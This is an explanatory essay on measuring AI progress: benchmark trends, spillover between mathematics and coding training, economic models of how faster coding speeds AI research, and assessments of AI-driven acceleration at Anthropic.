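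The fields with the clearest trends are therefore not a random sample. When Shi and colleagues plotted the best published scores over time, mathematics and software had the most data points. Tests involving long documents, or agents that use outside tools, had fewer results and often slower progress. Shi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which frequent testing encourages developers to optimise for a benchmark, and the rising scores attract more attention. A field outside this loop may improve more slowly because developers neglect it, or may only seem to because nobody runs its tests often enough to catch each new record.

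One way to estimate progress in these fields is to predict it from the scores we already have. Shi and colleagues tested a similar approach by hiding half of the scores in their data and predicting them from the rest. The typical error was 6 percentage points, but it ranged from 0.4 points on HumanEvalFix, a test of repairing code, to 17 on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench and 20 on FinanceAgent. Law was easier to predict, with an error of 3.5 points on LawBench, a test of Chinese law. Still, a forecaster who applied the trend in mathematics and coding to finance could be badly wrong.

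On this evidence, progress in mathematics and in much of software has clearly sped up since 2024. The speed-up is large enough to make the ECI, a broad index, rise faster, but many of the ECI's tests come from those same two fields. AI is also improving in other fields, in some cases very quickly, but we don't know whether it is improving faster than it did before reasoning models. Evaluators could find out more by giving older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same human-graded tasks as the newest ones, as long as developers keep the older models available. The tasks would have to range from easy to very hard so that scores would differ among the oldest models and among the newest.

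## Testing whether a gain in one skill raises the others

An accounting share assigns a gain on a coding test to coding, even if training in mathematics caused it. This made little difference in the invented four-domain example, where spillover added only a quarter of a point to the index. But if mathematics training raised coding scores half as much as it raised mathematics scores, the accounting share for mathematics would badly understate the contribution of that training.

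Scores that rise together aren't enough to show spillover, because laboratories may be improving each skill separately.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using only benchmarks that share at least five models with each of the others. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in other subjects nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

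Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Suppose three models from each of three generations take a mathematics test and a coding test. Every model beats all models from earlier generations on both tests, but within each generation the coding ranking is the reverse of the mathematics ranking. The rank correlation is then −1 within each generation but 0.8 across all nine models, which is higher than either of Epoch's medians.

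Epoch acknowledges this problem, since the models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models and five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark by release date, then correlated the models' distances above or below the line for each pair of benchmarks. All ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date is usually also good at coding for its date. This could be spillover, or some developers could have more money and spend it on every skill.

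### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis takes models' scores on many tests and finds the weighted sum that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With two positively correlated tests, measured in standard deviations, the first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is their difference. The sum shows how good a model is overall, and the difference shows which test it is better at. If the correlation is r, the sum accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, so a correlation of 0.6 gives 80% for the sum and 20% for the difference.

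In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham applied this method to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it behaves like a measure of general capability.

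The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

He also ran the analysis on random data of the same shape, because even random data produces some components by chance. The second component was only about as large as chance could explain. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents, and Epoch's separate estimates for mathematics and software are consistent with it.

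### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham considers two reasons why a single component could explain so much. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work. The two worlds predict similar benchmark scores, but they differ in other ways:

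| Situation | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A developer works on every skill | All scores rise | All scores rise |
| A developer concentrates on coding | Mathematics keeps up | Mathematics falls behind |
| A test is unlike anything in the training data | Better models do better on it | Better models may do no better on it |
| A developer adds only mathematics training | Coding improves too | Coding stays the same |

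Claudiness fits the contingent prediction in the second row. Burnham counts it as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because much of it would be unnecessary if general ability were enough. But developers might also buy these tasks because they improve other skills.

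To test the third row, Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data and checking whether it correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell which tests are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests would be unrepresentative.

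The common component could also come from model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed openly available models and concluded that their dominant common factor mostly reflects size. Because larger models do better on almost everything, growth in size could raise mathematics and coding scores together even if training in one did nothing for the other. Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn determine the scores. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on new tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

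### Evidence for more than one ability

Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA Diamond). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after he removed the trend over time. It seemed to weaken, with its share falling from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising.

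That may be right, but each period has only seven models. The older tests were also close to saturation by 2024, and when most models score near the top, small errors matter more and correlations fall. On a set of four benchmarks, the component's share dropped further, to 64%, after reasoning models arrived. That figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm a second factor.

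Krakauer also subtracted the common component from the scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He interprets this as models gaining in one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When all the tests have nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model must add up to about zero, so if one is high, others are low. With n tests and equally variable remainders, the subtraction alone gives an average correlation of −1/(n − 1). For five tests, that is −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found.

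His correlations after removing the time trend are more informative. School mathematics correlated most strongly with programming (0.90), and competition mathematics with science (0.86). The correlation between school mathematics and science was weaker (0.47). "Mathematics" may therefore need to be treated as more than one skill when measuring spillover.

In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version of the ECI with four abilities per model instead of one. Part of the motivation was that most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can represent both. The expected score has roughly this form:

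score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each a is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, d is the difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers didn't choose the four abilities in advance. They named each one after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most:

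| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests |

There is no separate ability for mathematics or for coding. FrontierMath belongs with science, and difficult software engineering with other long tasks.

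The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single-ability version did. Its advantage was about 1,000 on the researchers' measure of accuracy, with a margin of 33. However, the data included results for people as well as AI models, so some of the advantage probably comes from describing how people differ from AI, which is irrelevant to spillover between an AI's skills.

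The solution is also less certain than this margin suggests. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Repeated runs produced the same four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to be better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, which changed the agentic values of the human groups and of 18 older or smaller models, but not those of the newest models.

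Having four abilities doesn't rule out spillover either, since training in mathematics could raise two of them at once.

### Training on one skill and testing another

The French company Mistral tested for spillover directly in *Magistral* (2025), with a model of 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It used reinforcement learning on either mathematics problems or coding problems:

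| Training | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.2% | 22.7% |
| Mathematics only | 62.5% | 38.3% |
| Coding only | 49.7% | 42.7% |

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 15.6 points, about 78% of the gain from coding training. Coding training raised the mathematics score by 17.5 points, 58% of the gain from mathematics training.

An accounting share would be misleading here. On an index that averages the two tests, mathematics training alone adds about 23 points. The share would attribute a third of this gain to coding, even though the added training contained no coding problems.

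Mistral also trained a 24-billion-parameter model on both kinds of problem, and it scored 65.8% in mathematics and 46.4% in coding. If this run started from the same point as the others, which isn't certain, we have the four models needed to divide the rise by cause with the Shapley value:

| Added training | Index |
|---|---|
| Neither | 27.5 |
| Mathematics | 50.4 |
| Coding | 46.2 |
| Both | 56.1 |

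Mathematics training adds 23.0 points if it comes first but only 9.9 if it comes after coding training, so its Shapley value is 16.4. The Shapley value of coding training is 12.2. Each adds much less when it comes second, which suggests the model learns many of the same things from both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) found a smaller effect in models that were already good at reasoning. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, they gave two such models reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose from 37.6% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 53.1% to 58.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Both models improved on every coding topic in the test, not just the mathematical ones. A follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), found the same effect from stronger starting points. But when Chen and colleagues then trained the smaller model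 on code, its scores on two mathematics tests barely changed (+1.0 and −0.8 points).

### Why the training method matters

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

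| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two copies improved by about the same amount in mathematics, but one got better at coding and the other got worse. So to predict how a gain in mathematics will affect other skills, we need to know how the model was trained, not just how much it improved. An audit of more than 20 openly available models found the same contrast between the two training methods.

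Huan and colleagues summarise spillover in a "transferability index", which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain in mathematics. A small gain in mathematics or a large gain on one test can distort the index, so the individual scores are a better guide. One imitation-trained copy had an index of 741.5, far above the 79.6 for reinforcement learning, although its coding had got worse. Its mathematics had improved little, which made the denominator small, and its score on a planning test had jumped from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without the planning test, the index for reinforcement learning would fall to about 15.

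The planning score rose by more than 50 points with every training method, probably because Qwen3-14B-Base learned something basic, such as how to answer in the required format. The model had been pre-trained but had little training in answering questions, so almost any further training might have helped.

### What carries over from mathematics to code

Reinforcement learning on mathematics may improve coding because it teaches general habits, such as working for longer and checking intermediate steps. Huan and colleagues found that this training changed the model's choice of words very little. On one word problem, it altered the ranking of 15 tokens, compared with 390 for training by imitation. Across mathematics problems, the changes were concentrated in connecting words such as "But" and "So". In *Magistral*, scores rose with the length of the model's answers, and training on text alone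 improved its reasoning about images.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training a 3-billion-parameter model on games had little effect on its performance at games but improved its algebra results by 21.8%. The model can't have learned much about algebra from the games, so the gain more likely came from a general habit or a better answer format.

Spillover also seems to depend on what a model already knows. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in six domains. Mathematics, code and science, which are common in pre-training data, improved readily when the model trained on other domains. If reinforcement learning mainly helps a model use what it already knows, spillover will be largest in domains where the model learned a lot during pre-training.

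A model can learn to reason at length only once, so the large gains in Mistral's experiment may be mostly a one-off, which makes them hard to use in forecasts. Nvidia's already-trained models gained less, which fits this idea, although the two companies used different models and data.

### Skills further from mathematics

The evidence for spillover is weaker outside mathematics, code and science. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.19 points elsewhere. One model lost 23 points outside its training domain, which would account for about 1.3 points of the average fall if all the models counted equally. The models also differed in many other ways.

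Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance in the other, but did not reliably improve performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects like these also improved performance in mathematics and code. The pattern held when the researchers changed the training algorithm, the length of training and the starting model.

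Huan and colleagues found broader gains, but the experiments began at different stages of training, so the results may not conflict. Hu and colleagues started with models that could already answer questions and follow instructions. This is closer to a laboratory adding mathematics training to a finished model, so their comparison is probably the better guide to how such training affects performance in law or finance.

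Spillover can be small even between kinds of reasoning. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. On a separate puzzle test, only puzzle training made much difference. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training had inconsistent effects on coding but often improved mathematics, so spillover in one direction doesn't guarantee spillover in the other.

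### Mathematics and code in pre-training

All of these experiments add training to an existing model. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. They removed either the mathematics or the pure code and used more of the remaining data to keep the total amount of training the same.

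They report that including code lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% on average, and that including mathematics raised scores on Codeforces, a competitive programming test, by 37.11%. These are relative changes, so the second figure could represent a gain of only a point or two. Zhao and colleagues also say that the same pattern appears in four other versions of the model, two of which divide the work among 16 or 32 specialised "expert" networks. The detailed scores are less consistent:

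| Version | MATH-500, with code / without | OlympiadBench, with code / without | LiveCodeBench, with maths / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 4.9 / 5.6 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 6.1 / 5.4 |
| Standard, 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 8.5 / 9.3 |
| Standard, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.3 |

Code data lowered the score on one competition mathematics test in all four versions and raised it on another. Mathematics data raised the LiveCodeBench score in only one version, and all the LiveCodeBench scores were very low. The results show that more code doesn't always improve mathematics performance, but they don't establish a general rule in either direction.

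The experiment also combines spillover with the effect of changing the amount of code. When the researchers removed mathematics, they replaced it with other data, including more code. A lower coding score with mathematics included could therefore mean that the model saw less code. This is the relevant comparison for a laboratory with a fixed training budget, but to isolate spillover, we would have to keep the amount of code the same.

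Earlier studies reported that training on code improves general reasoning. Zhao and colleagues think the benefit came from documents that mix code with explanations, which they kept in the training data for all their models. They also replaced some ordinary mathematics data with material that has clearly structured steps. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56% in relative terms, while coding scores fell by about 1%. The form of the training material may matter as much as its subject.

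### Whether the results apply to frontier models

The controlled reinforcement-learning experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all far weaker than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Larger models might generalise better, but frontier models have already been trained extensively in both mathematics and code, so further training in one may improve the other less.

Another limitation is the coding test, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems that resemble mathematics competition problems. Professional software engineering involves finding the right part of a large project, using tools and recovering from mistakes over many steps. Mathematics training could help a lot with LiveCodeBench problems but hardly at all with professional software engineering.

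Some spillover from mathematics to algorithmic coding is likely in frontier models, but the 78% figure from Mistral's experiment is probably too high for them. There is much less reason to expect gains in law or finance. A laboratory could get a better estimate by leaving mathematics out of the reinforcement learning for one medium-sized model and testing it on long software projects as well as short problems. It would also need to repeat the runs, because a difference of a few points in a single run could be chance.

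## Estimating how much better coding speeds up AI research

Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also choose which questions to pursue, design experiments, wait for computers to run them, interpret the results and review each other's work. How much a better coding model speeds up research depends on how large a part of research coding is, and on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of computing power, good ideas or reviewers.

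### One case under three rules

Suppose a team spends 40% of its time on coding, and a new model makes coding ten times faster without affecting any other task. The simplest assumption is that every project still needs the same tasks in the same proportions. A project that used to take 100 days, 40 of them for coding, now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, so research goes 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast. In general,

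speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

where s is coding's original share of the time and g is how many times faster it becomes. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 60 days would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 100/60, or 1.67. This is Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a calculation among several processors.

A team with cheap code might change how it works, though. It could build five versions of an idea and test them all, instead of spending a week deciding which one to build. Economists often describe this kind of flexibility with a Cobb-Douglas function:

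research = coding^0.4 × other work^0.6

The team still spends 40% of its time on coding but gets ten times as much code, so research goes 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as fast. The speedup has no ceiling under this rule, because more code can always make up for less of something else.

Multiplying coding's share of the research team's time by its gain can overstate the effect of a large gain. Coding takes 40% of the time and its speed rises by 900%, so by this method research would speed up by 360%, to 4.6 times its original pace. The method resembles a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. According to the theorem, if an economy uses its resources efficiently, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Here, coding's share of the team's time replaces the sales share.

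| Coding becomes | Fixed proportions | Cobb-Douglas | Share times gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.56 | 2.51 | 4.60 |
| 100 times as fast | 1.66 | 6.31 | 40.60 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for a 10% gain but matters a great deal for a large one, partly because coding's share of the time may not stay at 40%. Under fixed proportions, coding takes only 4 of the 64 days after the tenfold gain, so a further doubling of its speed would save two days.

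Under Cobb-Douglas the share stays at 40%, but the shortcut still fails because it ignores compounding. A tenfold gain is equivalent to about 231 successive gains of 1%. Each one raises research output by 0.4%, so together they multiply it by about 2.5, not by the 4.6 that the shortcut gives.

### How easily one input can replace another

Fixed proportions and Cobb-Douglas are both special cases of a more general formula. It includes the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a team increases its use of code relative to other work when code becomes 1% cheaper relative to that work. Under fixed proportions σ is 0, and under Cobb-Douglas it is 1. For other values,

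speed-up = [s × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ − 1))

if the team can move its time freely between tasks. In the example, this gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.51 | No limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, the remaining work sets a ceiling, however good the coding model becomes.

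These figures cover only researchers' time, but AI laboratories also need a lot of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of staff and computing power, with an exponent of one third on staff, then a team that works 2.5 times as fast with the same computers speeds up research by only 2.5^(1/3) = 1.36 times. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and the computers are already fully occupied, faster coding doesn't speed up research at all.

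Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to infer it from changes in relative prices was inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the elasticity must be low.

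### From more code to more software

Software development offers better data, because online platforms record each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the estimated effect of using autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

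| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for merging) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues use the way gains shrink between stages to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. If the same value applied to the research team in the example, coding ten times faster would speed up research 1.7 times, and even instant coding wouldn't quite double its pace. But the value may well be different for AI research, because releasing an app is very different from finding a better way to train a model.

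A release isn't necessarily useful either. On four large app marketplaces, more new apps were released from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also misses most software that companies build for their own use, including the code AI laboratories use to train models.

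*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at one software company, whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

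AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of 14% to 18%, and neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, but developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

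The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and both new features and bug fixes increased, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People did more reviewing in total, but the company kept up mainly by moving review to automated tools. The share of changes it later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, though this measure wouldn't detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

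AI developers' public code shows some signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations and finds that people review about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. For "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

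### How Anthropic looks for acceleration

Anthropic monitors whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development, partly by using an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal. The two indexes can't be compared because too few scores connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public ones.

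Anthropic splits the index's trend over time at a chosen earlier model and fits a straight line to each part. It then calculates

slope ratio = later slope / earlier slope

A ratio of 2 means the index has risen twice as fast since the split as before it. Anthropic introduced this measure in April 2026 in its system card (a developer's description of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

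The ratio was above 1 for Mythos Preview, but its size depended heavily on the data and method. The summary *Claude Mythos Preview* gives a range from 1.86 to 4.3. Moving the split date alone can change the ratio for the same model. Suppose the old trend was 14 points a year and a new model lands 6 points above it. If the split is half a year before the new model, the index has risen by 13 points instead of the expected 7, a ratio of 1.9. If the split is three months before, the index has risen by 9.5 points instead of 3.5, a ratio of 2.7.

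The model's position was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. As with Epoch's index, the slopes depend on the assumption that points are the same size at every level.

Even a reliable ratio wouldn't show what caused the change, so Anthropic separately judges how much of any bend in the index came from AI. For Mythos Preview, it attributed the upward bend to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models available at the time.

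Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with almost 6 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't move the frontier, which means its score wasn't evidence of a slowdown. Claude Opus 5 gave little new information for a similar reason. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 in its *System Card* (2026), published in July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 5* that models had saturated the tests of autonomous research, which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

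In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It also said the model was far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

METR's outside assessment followed on 5 November, based on interviews with Anthropic's staff and internal data, including scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

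A doubling in one year doesn't contradict the September finding, because AI may not have caused all of it. If more computing power, more staff and new human ideas had together made development 1.4 times as fast, and AI had done the same, the pace would have roughly doubled even though AI's contribution was well below twofold. AI was also already helping researchers a year earlier, so a comparison with that year doesn't measure its full effect.

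Outsiders can't check how much of the increase came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it warns that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

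### How Anthropic's figures fit together

Three of Anthropic's statements from 2026 seem hard to reconcile:

| Date | Statement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Lines of code |
| August | Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development | Work that Claude led under human supervision |
| September | No sustained twofold acceleration from AI | The pace of AI development |

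The first comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The second figure was under 1% in February, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

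Amdahl's law shows how all three can be true. If Claude writes 80% of the code in the 100-day project, and this takes people no time, coding takes 8 days instead of 40. The project then takes 68 days, a speed-up of 1.47. If Claude instead leads 26% of all the work, again taking no human time, and everything else goes at the old speed, the speed-up is 1/0.74, or 1.35. To double the pace under fixed proportions, AI would have to save 50 of the 100 days.

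The real savings could be smaller because people still direct Claude and review its work, or larger if Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't write or lead, such as interpreting results.

Some of Claude's output also doesn't replace human work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. The fixes, though valuable, didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

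### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research, the research may produce still better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, the answer depends on an elasticity at each step, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

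(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency triples if developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both efficiency and research effort triple each year, so the first term is 1.

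They measure capability with the ECI and estimate the third term at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. At 15%, one extra point leads to 15% more effort, which makes algorithms 15% more efficient and adds one more point.

To roughly estimate AI's current effect for comparison with the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and that by the end it made them four times as productive, the figure in an Anthropic staff poll. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these numbers, the feedback is below the threshold and too weak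 to sustain acceleration.

Even 9% seems too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and if productivity only doubled, the estimate would fall to 4% per point. Total research effort rises less than staff productivity if computing power stays the same. The calculation also mixes two models, because the poll was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

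Other considerations point the opposite way. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. If most of the gain came from the last few points, the current figure could already be above 15%. The threshold is also uncertain:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Threshold per ECI point |
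|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues list tenfold growth in efficiency among the published estimates, and it would put the threshold below their 9%. Fivefold growth in research effort is an invented figure, but effort may well be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

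Comparing 9% with 15% is therefore a weak reason to rule out self-sustaining acceleration. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors call the paper's numbers "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress.

The feedback also needs only the skills that help with AI research, so software and mathematics could accelerate while office work continues at the same pace as before.

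### Will the bottlenecks ease?

AI is taking over parts of AI research besides coding. Anthropic gave AI agents the open safety problem of how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

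Some evidence suggests that models are also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Models may be useful for catching mistakes long before they can direct a research programme.

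Review may also become less of a constraint. Anthropic estimates that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. More capable models also bring in revenue, which can pay for more computers. Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, which AI can already help find, rather than from rare new ideas.

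However, small improvements may become harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Two tests of speeding up training code are consistent with this. On Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. That code had plenty of room for improvement, but METR gave six models code that participants in a public contest had already made 33 times as fast at training a small language model. The models could spend up to $10,000, but The Decoder reports that they made only small further gains.

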